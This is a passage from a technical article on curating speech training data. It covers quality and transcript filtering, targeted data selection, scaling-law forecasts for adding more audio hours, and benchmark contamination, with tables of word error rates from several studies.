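Equal numbers were not enough, because the type of audio mattered more than the language. As the team added noisy Greek to the training data, the model's accuracy on noisy English collapsed. Adding 577 hours of noisy English from meetings, with overlapping speech, prevented this, but adding 835 hours of clean studio English did not.

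No mixture met all the team's targets with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. With a mixture heavy in noisy Greek audio, the model needed about 1,500 training steps to get its error rate on such audio below 25.25%. But its accuracy at identifying the spoken language fell below the required 95% after about 250 steps. A rebalanced mixture kept language identification on target for 1,250 steps, but left the Greek error rate near 26%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact step counts are uncertain, but the gap between 250 and 1,500 is wide. The team gave up on a single model and now sends each recording to one of several specialised ones.

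Tencent balances the training data for Hy ASR 3.0 in two stages. The model trains first on a mixture balanced across domains, then on one with more dialect speech, more audio from difficult acoustic conditions and more examples with written context. Tencent reports that the second mixture let it cut the data for later supervised tuning to a tenth without losing accuracy.

### What a strict clean-audio threshold removes

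A quality predictor is reliable only for speech like its training examples. Petrocheilos and colleagues scored their Greek audio with UTMOS, a network trained mainly on English synthetic speech to predict how natural listeners would find a voice. The conventional cutoff of 3.0 would have removed 98.7% of the audio, including the clean read sentences in FLEURS.

They then scored recordings they knew to be good. Clean read Greek had a median of 2.72, clean read English 2.43 and real business meetings in Greek 1.83. English recorded by volunteers on their own equipment scored 3.35, higher than the clean read English, so the score did not rank the recordings sensibly. The team moved the cut to 1.30, just below the noisiest real meeting speech, and lost 10.6% of the audio. These figures measure lost audio, not lost accuracy, but the experiment with 835 hours of studio English suggests that a recogniser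 trained only on audio that passes a strict cut would do badly in noisy rooms.

Other projects could easily copy this calibration method. A developer scores known good examples from each language and setting, then sets the threshold from those scores. Petrocheilos and colleagues use the same method to check how well each transcript fits its audio. They discard a segment if its mismatch score is more than 1.5 times the 95th-percentile score of clean read speech in that language.

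There is less direct evidence on accented and children's speech, but transcript filters tend to remove speech that recognisers handle poorly, which includes both. Hy ASR 3.0 has a word error rate of 5.84% on English speeches from the European Parliament and 15.27% on the accented portion of the same collection. Its character error rate is 3.18% on Tencent's general Mandarin test and 6.25% on a test that combines children and older adults.

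Kim and colleagues filtered segments by DNSMOS, transcript errors and proportion of speech, and published the share of each collection that passed. The filter kept 97.7% of LibriTTS-R, a collection of cleaned-up audiobooks. It kept 71.8% of the English from the European Parliament, where many speakers have another first language, and 48.2% of the noisier part of People's Speech, an open collection. Incomplete transcripts, which were common in the parliamentary collection, may also have contributed to its losses.

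Even the human ratings used to train the predictors depend on who gave them. *MOS-Bias* (2026) reports that male listeners give higher ratings than female listeners, and that predictors trained on ratings from both groups end up closer to the men's. The difference between the groups is small and almost disappears for excellent recordings, but it reaches 0.167 points for poor ones, and developers place their thresholds at that end of the scale.

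Another approach judges a recording by how well it trains a model. *TTSOps* (2025) trains a synthesiser on loosely screened data, generates speech in each person's voice, and predicts how natural the results sound. A second model learns to estimate that rating from each original recording, on the assumption that similar training audio produces similar synthetic speech. The developer can then drop individual recordings and keep the speaker's others. A slightly noisy recording that trains the model well should pass this test but might fall below a DNSMOS threshold. However, the method needs a round of training and synthesis before any filtering, and it still relies on an automatic quality score.

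### Gains from filtering by sound

Kim and colleagues tested their filters by training nine versions of a synthesiser with 300 million parameters. Each version trained for the number of steps needed for one pass through the unfiltered pool, so versions with less data repeated it more often. The table gives the WER for seven of them. The "varied" test is the team's own mixture of clean, noisy, conversational and emotional recordings. The last column gives each version's average rank among the nine across all the measures, including similarity to the speaker's voice, and lower is better.

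| Filter | Segments removed | Common voice-cloning test | Difficult sentences | Varied recordings | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.19% | 8.53% | 4.30% | 4.9 |
| All three scores combined | 15% | 2.00% | 8.14% | 4.46% | 3.4 |
| DNSMOS | 15% | 1.97% | 7.33% | 4.67% | 3.6 |
| Transcript mismatch | 15% | 1.99% | 8.20% | 3.66% | 4.5 |
| All three scores combined | 50% | 2.32% | 7.56% | 4.83% | 4.9 |
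| DNSMOS | 50% | 1.98% | 7.20% | 5.34% | 4.7 |
| Transcript mismatch | 50% | 2.20% | 9.88% | 4.96% | 7.6 |

The team chose the combined filter at 15%, which has the best average rank. It ranks each segment on all three scores and averages the ranks, so one bad score does not by itself exclude a segment. PilotTTS's filter, by contrast, requires a segment to pass every check. The gain is modest. On varied recordings the chosen filter did slightly worse than no filter, and only the transcript check clearly helped.

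As the DNSMOS rows show, removing half the segments with a strict acoustic filter improved results on the difficult sentences but raised the error rate on varied recordings from 4.30% to 5.34%. The filter also did not make the synthetic speech sound cleaner, since its DNSMOS was almost the same with and without filtering on all three tests that measured it (3.14 for both in the voice-cloning test, for example).

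A test on a different kind of model gave a similar result. *Rethinking Training Targets, Architectures and Data Quality for Universal Speech Enhancement* (2026) trains networks to clean up noisy speech, using 2,518 hours of audio from which competition organisers had already removed anything with a DNSMOS below 3. Using a second quality score to remove another 12 hours produced a better network than training on all 2,518. A much stricter cut left 629 hours, and the network trained on those was ahead early in training but then fell behind, probably because it had too little data.

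### Gains from filtering by transcript

Bad transcripts harm recognisers more than bad sound does, and removing them gives the largest measured gains from filtering. Ngo and colleagues collected 3 million hours of English audio with transcripts from the web, but many of the transcripts turned out to be the output of older recognisers. Cutting the audio into segments and removing other languages left about 2 million hours. They then trained a small recogniser (39 million parameters) on differently filtered versions of the data and averaged its WER over 14 test sets of short recordings.

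| Filter | Hours left | Share left | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 2,010,447 | 100% | 37.2% |
| Remove transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1,367,506 | 68.0% | 32.4% |
| Remove transcripts with repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 60.1% | 22.7% |
| Remove repeated lines and mostly capitals | 1,139,722 | 56.7% | 21.9% |
| Remove repeated lines, mostly capitals and mostly lower case | 944,106 | 47.0% | 22.6% |
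| Remove transcripts that disagree with a machine transcript | 908,923 | 45.2% | 20.7% |

Captions often scroll, so each line appears twice, and a recogniser trained on them learns to write things twice. Checking whether each line exactly matches the one before takes almost no computing, and removing the repeats cut the error rate by 14.5 percentage points. Mostly lower-case text is another sign of machine captions, but removing it after the repeats were gone discarded nearly 200,000 more hours of audio and made the recogniser slightly worse.

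The last filter compares the web transcript with a machine transcript of the same audio. It discards a whole recording if the WER between them exceeds 50%, or a single segment if it exceeds 70%. The machine transcript can contain some errors, because the aim is to find text that belongs to other audio or is out of sync. This filter had the best result of any in the table, but it requires transcribing all the audio first.

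Applying this comparison together with the repeated-line and capitals filters produced a final dataset of about a million hours. Ngo and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on data from it, and the filtered data gave lower error rates than the unfiltered data at every size they compared. Their 769-million-parameter model had an average WER of 12.8% on short recordings, compared with 12.4% for the equivalent Whisper model.

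Tadevosyan and colleagues saw no such gain from their character-rate filter, which had few bad transcripts to remove. By contrast, transcripts with repeated lines covered about 40% of the web audio. A developer can estimate the likely gain before training by reading a few hundred transcripts and counting the bad ones.

### Half the data: Granary and Hy ASR 3.0

According to two well-known claims, a filtered corpus can even match or beat one about twice its size. Granary has published numbers to support its claim. Koluguri and colleagues trained two 120-million-parameter recognisers on European Parliament speech, one with their own transcripts and filters and the other with those of the earlier MOSEL dataset. The table gives WER, ignoring punctuation and capitals.

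| | MOSEL | Granary |
|---|---|---|
| **English training hours** | 23,500 | 14,000 |
| Average over a public leaderboard's test sets | 12.68% | 12.57% |
| FLEURS | 15.77% | 13.93% |
| Common Voice | 26.16% | 26.40% |
| European Parliament | 7.39% | 7.25% |
| **Croatian training hours** | 2,700 | 2,100 |
| FLEURS | 17.90% | 17.14% |
| European Parliament | 20.77% | 20.38% |

The abstract reports a saving of about 50%, but the figure is 40% for English and 22% for Croatian. In English, the average error rates are practically equal, with Granary clearly better on FLEURS and slightly worse on Common Voice.

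Both recognisers trained for 80,000 steps of about 10 hours of audio each, or 800,000 hours counting repeats. The Granary model went through its recordings about 57 times and the MOSEL model about 34 times. Using less data therefore reduced the hours of audio to store and transcribe, but not the computing needed for training.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of Granary's stricter filters from that of its new transcripts, and it lacks a model trained on a random 14,000 hours of MOSEL's set. *Which Data Matter?*, from Apple, suggests that such a model might have done nearly as well. When Apple's researchers cut a random sample of Granary's English from roughly 20,500 hours to 10,200, the WER of a recogniser of about the same size rose only from 6.7% to 7.1% on clean audiobooks, and from 6.3% to 6.4% on TED talks. Filtering may therefore have helped less than the table suggests.

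Tencent makes a stronger claim with less evidence. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* states that domain balancing, together with "data compression" that removes redundant audio and favours informative samples, produced a better model from 50% of the original training data. It does not explain whether 50% refers to hours or to examples. The report's tables compare the finished system with competitors and with its own preview version, but the report gives no error rate for a model trained on the full data. The preview cannot serve as that baseline, because the report does not say that the two versions differ only in their data. Tencent's team lists a closer evaluation of each training stage as future work.

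The claim may well be true. Tens of millions of crawled hours must contain a lot of repetition, and Apple's random samples show that a recogniser can lose little accuracy when most of a corpus is removed. But nobody outside Tencent can tell how large the improvement was, or whether balancing or compression produced it.

### Choosing the 5% that resembles the target

Apple's researchers wanted a recogniser for one particular kind of speech, such as TED talks. They had 102,458 hours of English from Granary and selected the recordings most like the target, rather than removing bad ones.

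Their method compares recordings by their embeddings, much as diarisation compares voices. The relevance of a candidate x is its similarity to the closest example y in a small target set:

relevance(x) = max over y of sim(x, y)

Taking the most relevant recordings would give many near-copies of one another. The researchers therefore used a rule called maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which adds recordings step by step and penalises any candidate that resembles a recording s already chosen:

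MMR(x) = λ × relevance(x) − (1 − λ) × max over s of sim(x, s)

They set λ to 0.7, so a candidate's score is 0.7 times its relevance minus 0.3 times its similarity to something already selected. Suppose candidate A has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.90. It scores 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.29. Candidate B is slightly less relevant, at 0.75, but its similarity is only 0.40, so it scores 0.525 − 0.12 = 0.405 and the software selects it over A.

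The target sets were small, from 1.6 hours of TED talks to 27 hours of Common Voice, and did not have to overlap with the final test. The researchers tried three kinds of embedding. One represents the speaker and recording conditions, another, from a model called WavLM, represents the speech sounds, and a third, from SBERT, represents the meaning of the transcript. "Fusion" combines all three. The table gives WER on LibriSpeech audiobooks, Common Voice and TED talks. The researchers made a separate 5% selection, about 5,100 hours, for each target.

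| Model size and training data | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, harder | Common Voice | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters: all 102,458 hours | 12.5% | 23.2% | 36.6% | 11.0% |
| 9 million: random 5% | 12.5% | 23.5% | 37.1% | 10.7% |
| 9 million: 5% by length of clip | 13.2% | 23.8% | 36.5% | 10.8% |
| 9 million: 5% by speaker | 10.8% | 20.9% | 34.4% | 9.6% |
| 9 million: 5% by sounds | 10.3% | 20.6% | 33.6% | 9.2% |
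| 9 million: 5% by meaning | 8.9% | 18.4% | 35.7% | 9.9% |
| 9 million: 5% by fusion | **7.9%** | **17.2%** | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| 107 million: all 102,458 hours | 6.7% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 6.5% |
| 107 million: random 5% | 7.1% | 14.9% | 26.2% | 6.9% |
| 107 million: 5% by fusion | **4.4%** | **10.7%** | **23.6%** | **5.9%** |

The headline 36.8% reduction in error rate, from 12.5% to 7.9%, was on clean LibriSpeech and is the best case. Compared with training on a random 5% of the data, the same small model made 26.8% fewer errors on the harder LibriSpeech set, 12.1% fewer on TED talks and 8.4% fewer on Common Voice. Selecting data by meaning worked best for audiobooks, whose vocabulary and sentences are unlike those of online video, while selecting by the sounds of speech worked best for Common Voice and TED talks.

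All the models trained for the same 500,000 steps, which is at most about 556,000 hours of audio, counting repeats. They went through the full corpus about five times, or through each 5% selection more than 100 times. Selecting recordings that resembled the test data therefore did not shorten training.

Most of the gain came from relevance. When the rule only avoided repetition (λ = 0), selection by speaker gave a WER of 14.0% on clean LibriSpeech, worse than using everything. The WER was 10.1% when only relevance counted (λ = 1), slightly better than at the standard λ of 0.7. Only selection by meaning clearly benefited from balancing the two. Real data from the target domain is better still when there is enough of it. The small model trained on LibriSpeech's own 960 hours reached 5.2%, against 7.9% for the best selection from Granary.

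The result may not carry over to the large recognisers and speech language models that train on millions of hours. A model with 9 million parameters is too small to learn everything in 100,000 varied hours, so recordings unlike the target take up capacity it needs. This effect should weaken in larger models. It showed little sign of doing so at 107 million parameters, where selection still cut the error rate on clean LibriSpeech by 34%, but the largest Whisper model has about 15 times as many parameters. Randomly cutting the data to 5% also hurt the larger of Apple's two models more. Its results on clean LibriSpeech got about 6% worse, while the smaller model's did not get worse.

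A general model also has no single target domain to select data for. When the researchers chose one 5% selection for all their test domains, the gains shrank or vanished. Selection by sounds, averaged over the targets, gave an error rate of 37.9% on Common Voice, worse than the 36.6% from the full corpus. Selection by speaker gave 11.8% or 12.6% on clean LibriSpeech, depending on how the researchers combined the targets, against 10.8% when LibriSpeech was the only target. Compromising between three targets already reduced accuracy, and a general recogniser has to handle hundreds of languages, accents and settings, most of which have no target set.

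## How to measure what more hours buy

Apple found that a speech recogniser trained on a random 5% of Granary can be only slightly worse than one trained on all of it. A developer with 8 million processed hours therefore cannot assume that another 8 million would help much. Before paying for them, the developer can estimate the gain by training models on smaller amounts of the existing audio, fitting a curve to their error rates and extending it to 16 million hours.

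### The formula and its floor

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or error from its size, its data or its computing budget. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and in most of these models it is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, write the law as

L(x) = L∞ + βx^α

Here x is the quantity being varied, such as hours of audio, and L(x) is the loss after training with that amount. The exponent α is negative, so the second term shrinks as x grows, and β is the size of that term when x is 1. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited data. If α is −0.5, each doubling of x multiplies the second term by 2^−0.5, or about 0.71, which removes about 29% of the gap between the loss and L∞.

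Researchers also fit the word error rate directly:

WER(x) = βx^α

This version has no floor: each doubling of hours removes the same share of all the remaining errors, so enough hours would reach any target. Chen and colleagues found that it predicted error rates well when they varied the model's size or the computing budget. The amount of training audio in a language was a weaker predictor, explaining only about half of the variation in error rates between languages. *GSLM2* (2026) nevertheless fits the same formula to hours, for models that learn language from speech.

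In practice the error rate has a floor. *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models* (2023) attributes it to noise in the data and to mistakes that even an ideal system would make, such as when a mumbled word could be either of two words. Errors in the test transcripts raise the floor further. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) found likely errors in about 3% of the reference words of VoxPopuli, a common test made from European Parliament recordings, so a perfect transcriber would score a WER of around 3%. Human transcribers also disagree. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), two human transcripts of the same clips differed by 2.57%, while the machine's error rate was 5.14%.

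### A forecast from invented numbers

The error rates in the second column are invented. The other columns show the two formulas fitted to them, with x in millions of hours.

| Hours | Invented WER | No floor: 7.88x^−0.188 | Floor: 4.05 + 3.94x^−0.515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.0% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| 2 million | 6.8% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 4 million | 6.0% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| 8 million | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
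| 16 million (forecast) | | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 100 million (forecast) | | 3.3% | 4.4% |

The formula without a floor becomes a straight line when we take logarithms of the hours and the error rates. The slope of the best line through the four points means that each doubling of the hours cuts the error rate by about 12%. To fit the formula with a floor, we can use the rate at which the gains shrink. The three doublings removed 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points, each gain roughly 0.7 times the one before. If that continues, all later doublings together will remove about 1.4 points, which puts the floor near 4%.

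The forecasts with and without an error floor differ by 0.3 points at 16 million hours and by 1.1 points at 100 million. They differ even more in the hours needed to reach a given error rate. The forecast without a floor reaches 4% at 37 million hours, while the one with a floor of 4.05% never reaches it.

We can't tell from the four points which formula is right. The straight line fits well, with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the curve with a floor fits almost exactly. Curves with floors of 3% and 4.5% also come within 0.07 percentage points of every measurement, which is less than the uncertainty of about 0.1 points in an error rate near 6% measured on 50,000 words. Those two curves forecast error rates of 4.0% and 4.7% at 100 million hours.

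Real data leave the same ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of scaling results and searched for curves that fitted them at least as well as the standard method's curve. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing measured. The curves' estimates of the computing needed to reach the same loss then differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

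Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that estimates of the floor varied widely from one sample of training runs to another. When they compared two text model designs, which one eventually won depended on whether each had its own floor or both shared one. Leaving out the floor also distorts the slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that doing so changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two for six text models.

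The best check is to fit each formula to all the runs except the largest and see which one predicts that run better. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) does this for image-text models, and the formula with a floor consistently came closer. With the invented numbers, a fit to the first three points predicts 5.2% at 8 million hours without a floor and 5.5% with one, compared with the invented result of 5.4%. Long forecasts can still fail with a floor. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), forecasts that included a floor failed within a tenfold extension for one model and a thirtyfold extension for another. A forecast for 16 million hours extends the invented data by a factor of two, and one for 100 million hours by a factor of 12.5.

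### Designing the experiment

The corpora should be nested random subsets, so that the 4-million-hour set contains all of the 2-million-hour set. Otherwise a difference between two models may come from which recordings each one received rather than how many. The developer should draw whole programmes, because drawing segments would put part of nearly every podcast in every subset and make the smaller sets unrealistically varied.

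A developer can train on random subsets of a corpus to predict the effect of adding more of the same audio. But the next 8 million hours may well come from another source, or from what remains after the developer has taken the best material. Chen and colleagues found that error rates in several languages had stopped improving as they added hours from the same mixture, then fell considerably when they added YouTube audio. To measure the effect of a new source separately from the effect of more hours, a developer can replace a million hours of the existing corpus with a million from the new source.

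Several model sizes are necessary because a small model may be unable to use more data. Lourie and colleagues use the standard formula for text models, which gives each its own term:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. If the model-size term is large, doubling D barely changes the total. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) separated the effects of model size and data by training 21 speech models of 2 to 11 layers on between 134 and 23,000 hours of audio.

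The range of model sizes tested also affects the result. In the short runs of *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), which trained models on paired audio and text, the smallest of five models always performed best, so the best size may have been smaller still. The speech-text models in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) all trained on 500 billion tokens. By the project's own scaling law, that was 940 times the most compute-efficient amount for the smallest model and 4.5 times for the largest. Testing only the smallest model would probably make extra hours appear to have no benefit.

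The developer must also decide what to hold constant during training:

| Distinct hours | Equal steps: passes over the data | Equal passes: trained hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16 | 2 million |
| 2 million | 8 | 4 million |
| 4 million | 4 | 8 million |
| 8 million | 2 | 16 million |

With equal steps, every model trains on 16 million hours, and only the variety of the audio changes. With equal passes, a model with more audio also trains for longer, so the curve mixes the effect of the extra audio with that of the extra computing. Equal steps are therefore the better default for deciding whether to buy audio. However, the models with the least audio may start to memorise it, since they repeat the same recordings up to 16 times. Developers can limit this by measuring the loss on separate audio during training and using the version with the lowest loss, much as Droppo and Elibol stopped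 training when that loss began to rise. Equal passes suit a developer who would train for longer on more audio anyway and accounts for the extra computing.

Each model also needs well-tuned training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Lourie and colleagues tested small text models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were easier to tune.

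Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a gain is due to chance. Evaluations should also report results for each language. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that when a recogniser based on Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained on up to 300 hours per language instead of 150, the character error rate fell by an average of 4.4 points in five languages but rose by 5 points in Swahili. The overall change was not statistically significant.

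### Test sets without copies and with hard speech

A larger crawl is likely to contain more copies of test recordings, and this alone can make the error rate fall as hours increase. Comparing files byte by byte can miss these copies. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) checked three collections of infant sounds this way and found no overlap between training and test audio, but lining up the waveforms revealed 13 pairs of identical recordings saved as different files and five pairs of slices from one long recording. Embeddings can supply a shortlist of possible copies, but people then need to listen to the pairs. The audit in *EvA* (2026) did this and found no consistent duplication below a similarity of 0.80.

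A recogniser built on a text model can inherit contamination from that model's training data. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, found nearly two-thirds of LibriSpeech's development and test transcripts in the Pile, a public text corpus, because both draw on the same free e-books. They then trained text models with and without leaked books and built recognisers on them. The contaminated recognisers gave significantly higher probabilities to the leaked sentences, but their error rates hardly changed. Such contamination therefore affects loss curves more than WER curves.

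Developers can also tune models to a test without training on it. Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open recognisers on VoxPopuli, where 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion of a widely used copy. The models with the lowest error rates were the most likely to reproduce mistakes in the reference transcripts, such as leaving out an audible "Thank you" before "Mr President". Some supplied numbers that the researchers had silenced. These effects were often weaker on parliamentary recordings from June 2026, after the models' training data ended. A companion post by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, advises separating test from training audio by date or speaker instead of at random. Developers can go further by recording part of the test after the crawl.

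The test should include difficult speech, since easy speech may have no errors left for more data to remove. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes scripted speech in American accents as often saturated. It adds about 30 hours of private recordings, including conversations and British, Indian, Canadian and Australian accents. The measured benefit of more data can also double depending on the test. *Monsoon* (2026), which presents a collection of spontaneous Indian speech, tuned Whisper on 1,000 hours, 2,000 hours and the full corpus of about 3,500 hours per language. The extra audio cut errors by 11% to 14% on one test and by 21% to 25% on another.

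### Why published gains are hard to read

Many papers plot a score against the hours processed during a single training run, as Xiaomi does for MiMo-Audio. The model halfway through such a run differs from one fully trained on half the corpus, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and a model has not converged while its learning rate is still high. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore trained 28 text models from scratch, each with a learning-rate schedule that ended at its own data budget.

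Comparisons between finished systems have a different problem, because other things change along with the hours. Whisper large-v3 trained on about seven times as many hours as the first Whisper, but most of the extra audio had machine transcripts instead of web captions. A speech model built from a trained text model starts with much of the vocabulary and grammar it needs, so its first hours of audio appear to improve it more than they would improve a model trained from scratch.

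Even careful experiments can understate the benefit of more data. In *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR*, Mu, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers on random subsets of 2,000 to 10,000 hours of Chinese speech. In their best method, the encoder had already trained on all 10,000 hours, so even the 2,000-hour model benefited from the other 8,000. The curve is therefore probably flatter than it would be if each model had trained only on its own subset.

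A flat curve may also mean that the score has reached its limit. In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, the loss kept following a power law while most measures of how the speech sounded levelled off near the scores of real recordings.

### Sudden jumps

Some abilities of large models seem to appear abruptly, which would make any forecast from smaller models unreliable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A scoring rule that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. For example, if a recogniser's word error rate halves three times, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, and errors occur independently, the share of 20-word sentences with no mistakes rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60%.

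Du and colleagues replied with scores that give partial credit. On two multiple-choice exams, their text models scored no better than guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. They found the same turning point in the probability the models gave to the correct option. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds and found that the results fell into two distinct groups, even on a continuous score. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

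A developer should therefore record a continuous score alongside any pass-or-fail one, and repeat runs near an apparent jump. If the jump disappears, the developer can use the curve to make a forecast. If it remains, the developer could not have predicted it from smaller runs and has no good estimate of what the next doubling of hours might add.

### Comparing a doubling with its rivals

For the formula with a floor, the forecast gain from doubling the hours is

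WER(x) − WER(2x) = βx^α(1 − 2^α)

In the invented example, βx^α is 1.35 points at 8 million hours, which is the most that more audio of the same kind could remove. Doubling the hours would remove 30% of that, or 0.4 points. The formula without a floor gives a reduction of 0.65 points, so the developer can treat 0.4 to 0.65 points as the likely range.

The computing needed to add data is easier to estimate. *MOSS-Speech* kept 44% of its raw audio, and at that rate 8 million more usable hours require about 18 million raw ones. Published pipelines process 21 to 35 hours of audio per GPU-hour, so preparing the raw audio would take 520,000 to 870,000 GPU-hours. The same GPU time could instead be used to run the existing 8 million hours through the whole pipeline about twice, with better recognisers or a vote between several, or to train a larger model. Rebalancing languages and domains needs little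 computing beyond the test runs.

The developer can try each alternative on a subset, with equal steps and the same test, and divide the fall in error rate by the full cost. Better labels can also lower the floor by removing mistakes that the transcribing model always makes. If new transcripts cut the error rate by 0.8 points for the price of doubling the corpus, they are the better purchase under either formula. If they cut it by 0.2 points, the extra hours are better. At 0.5 points, the answer depends on whether there is a floor, which the developer can test with another training run at a larger scale. The developer should fit the curve again before the next purchase. If there is a floor, going from 16 to 32 million hours would remove only another 0.3 points, while requiring twice as much new audio as the previous doubling.

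## Returns in speech recognition and speech synthesis

Several teams have each trained a single recogniser design on different amounts of audio and published the error rate for each amount. Such experiments are rarer in speech synthesis, where most of the evidence comes from comparing finished systems.

### Early measurements: voice commands and Whisper

In 2021 Droppo and Elibol, of Amazon's Alexa group, fitted a scaling law to speech models, varying both model size and hours of training audio about a hundredfold. Their 23,000 hours of audio consisted of English commands and questions that people had spoken to devices across a room at home. Software described the sound with 64 numbers, 100 times a second, and each model learned to predict ten consecutive sets of these numbers rather than to transcribe speech. The loss was the size of the prediction error.

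In their law, the hours, the number of parameters and the irreducible loss each set a lower limit on the loss, and a fully trained model ends up close to the highest of the three. A model limited by audio needed 14 times as many hours to lower its loss by 5%, while one limited by parameters needed about 25 times as many parameters. A developer who doubled the model therefore needed only 1.77 times as much audio to match. By the fitted constants, the limit set by the hours falls to the irreducible loss of 0.316 at roughly 4,000 hours, after which more commands of the same kind could hardly help a model of any size.

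Two different network designs levelled off at about the same loss, so Droppo and Elibol suspected that the audio set this limit. But their audio was all of one narrow kind, and a corpus of podcasts, lectures and phone calls should take much longer to exhaust. They left the connection between this loss and word errors to later work.

In 2022, Radford and colleagues measured transcription directly. They trained the medium-sized Whisper model (769 million parameters) on their whole dataset and on random samples of 0.5% to 8% of it. For each amount of data, they kept the version with the lowest loss on separate audio. The English column averages 12 test sets. The multilingual column covers the languages that Whisper shares with FLEURS, a test of read sentences in 102 languages. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

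| Hours | English WER | Multilingual WER | Translation into English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% | 0.2 |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% | 1.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% | 7.9 |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% | 13.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% | 24.8 |

The first doubling of the audio removed 36% of the English errors, and the fourth removed 11% of those remaining. The last step multiplied the audio by 12.5 but removed only 9% of the remaining errors, less than 3% per doubling. Those final 627,000 hours lowered the English error rate by one percentage point.

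Errors in other languages fell by about a fifth with every doubling of the data up to 54,486 hours, and by about 6% per doubling after that. Training on the full dataset gave an error rate of 29.2%, compared with about 16% if the earlier trend had continued. Gains in translation slowed at the same point, from more than 5 BLEU points per doubling to about 1.5.

Results for English probably flattened earlier because English had most of the audio. The 8% sample contained about 9,400 hours of transcribed speech in other languages, or roughly 100 hours for each of 96 languages. The full dataset averaged about 1,200 hours per language, so most of these languages still had as little audio as English had in the smallest samples.

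Radford and colleagues offered two explanations for the slowdown. Their models may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from all the audio. Alternatively, more audio may have been of little further use. In support of the second explanation, they found that professional transcribers beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point on 25 English recordings. But later recognisers made far fewer errors than Whisper on several of the same English test sets, so 9.9% cannot have been the lowest achievable error rate on those tests. The model and its training were therefore at least part of what limited Whisper's accuracy.

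An easy test can also fail to show the benefit of varied training audio. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for LibriSpeech. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, but over 13 other tests Whisper averaged 12.8% and the wav2vec 2.0 model 29.3%.

Across languages, the full Whisper model's transcription error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in hours of training audio. The hours accounted for 83% of the variation between languages (on logarithmic scales). For translation they accounted for only 24%, partly because of bad labels. Welsh, for example, seemed to have 9,000 hours of speech with English translations, more than French or Spanish, but most of this was English audio with English captions that the language classifier had mislabelled as Welsh.

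A comparison between languages does not show what happens when a developer adds audio to one of them. Languages with more hours also tend to have more closely related languages in the corpus, and Whisper did worse than training hours would predict in languages with their own scripts, such as Hebrew, Telugu and Korean. In *The Limits of Data Scaling*, Liang, Ballier and colleagues examined another possible cause by recording which tokens, the pieces of text from which Whisper builds its transcripts, the model considered while transcribing 49 languages. The number of different tokens depended little on a language's training hours, so a narrow vocabulary is an unlikely explanation for poor results in languages with little training audio.

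### Model size against hours of audio

In 2025, Chen and colleagues varied model size and hours of training data separately in OWLS, a set of models that transcribe and translate speech. They trained seven models, with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, on the same 180,000 hours from 25 public collections in 150 languages. They trained five more, each with one billion parameters, on amounts from 11,250 to 360,000 hours. Every model trained for 675,000 steps of 256 clips each with the same settings, so models with less data repeated it more often.

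Larger models made fewer errors in nearly every language. For each language, a power law in the number of parameters accounted for about 95% of the variation in error rate. Chen and colleagues reported how well these power laws fit but not their exponents, though their error rates on FLEURS allow an estimate. The last column below compares the models with one billion and 18 billion parameters. An exponent of −0.08 means that doubling the parameters removes about 5% of the errors, and −0.30 means about 19%.

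| Language | Training hours | 0.25 billion parameters | 1 billion | 18 billion | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
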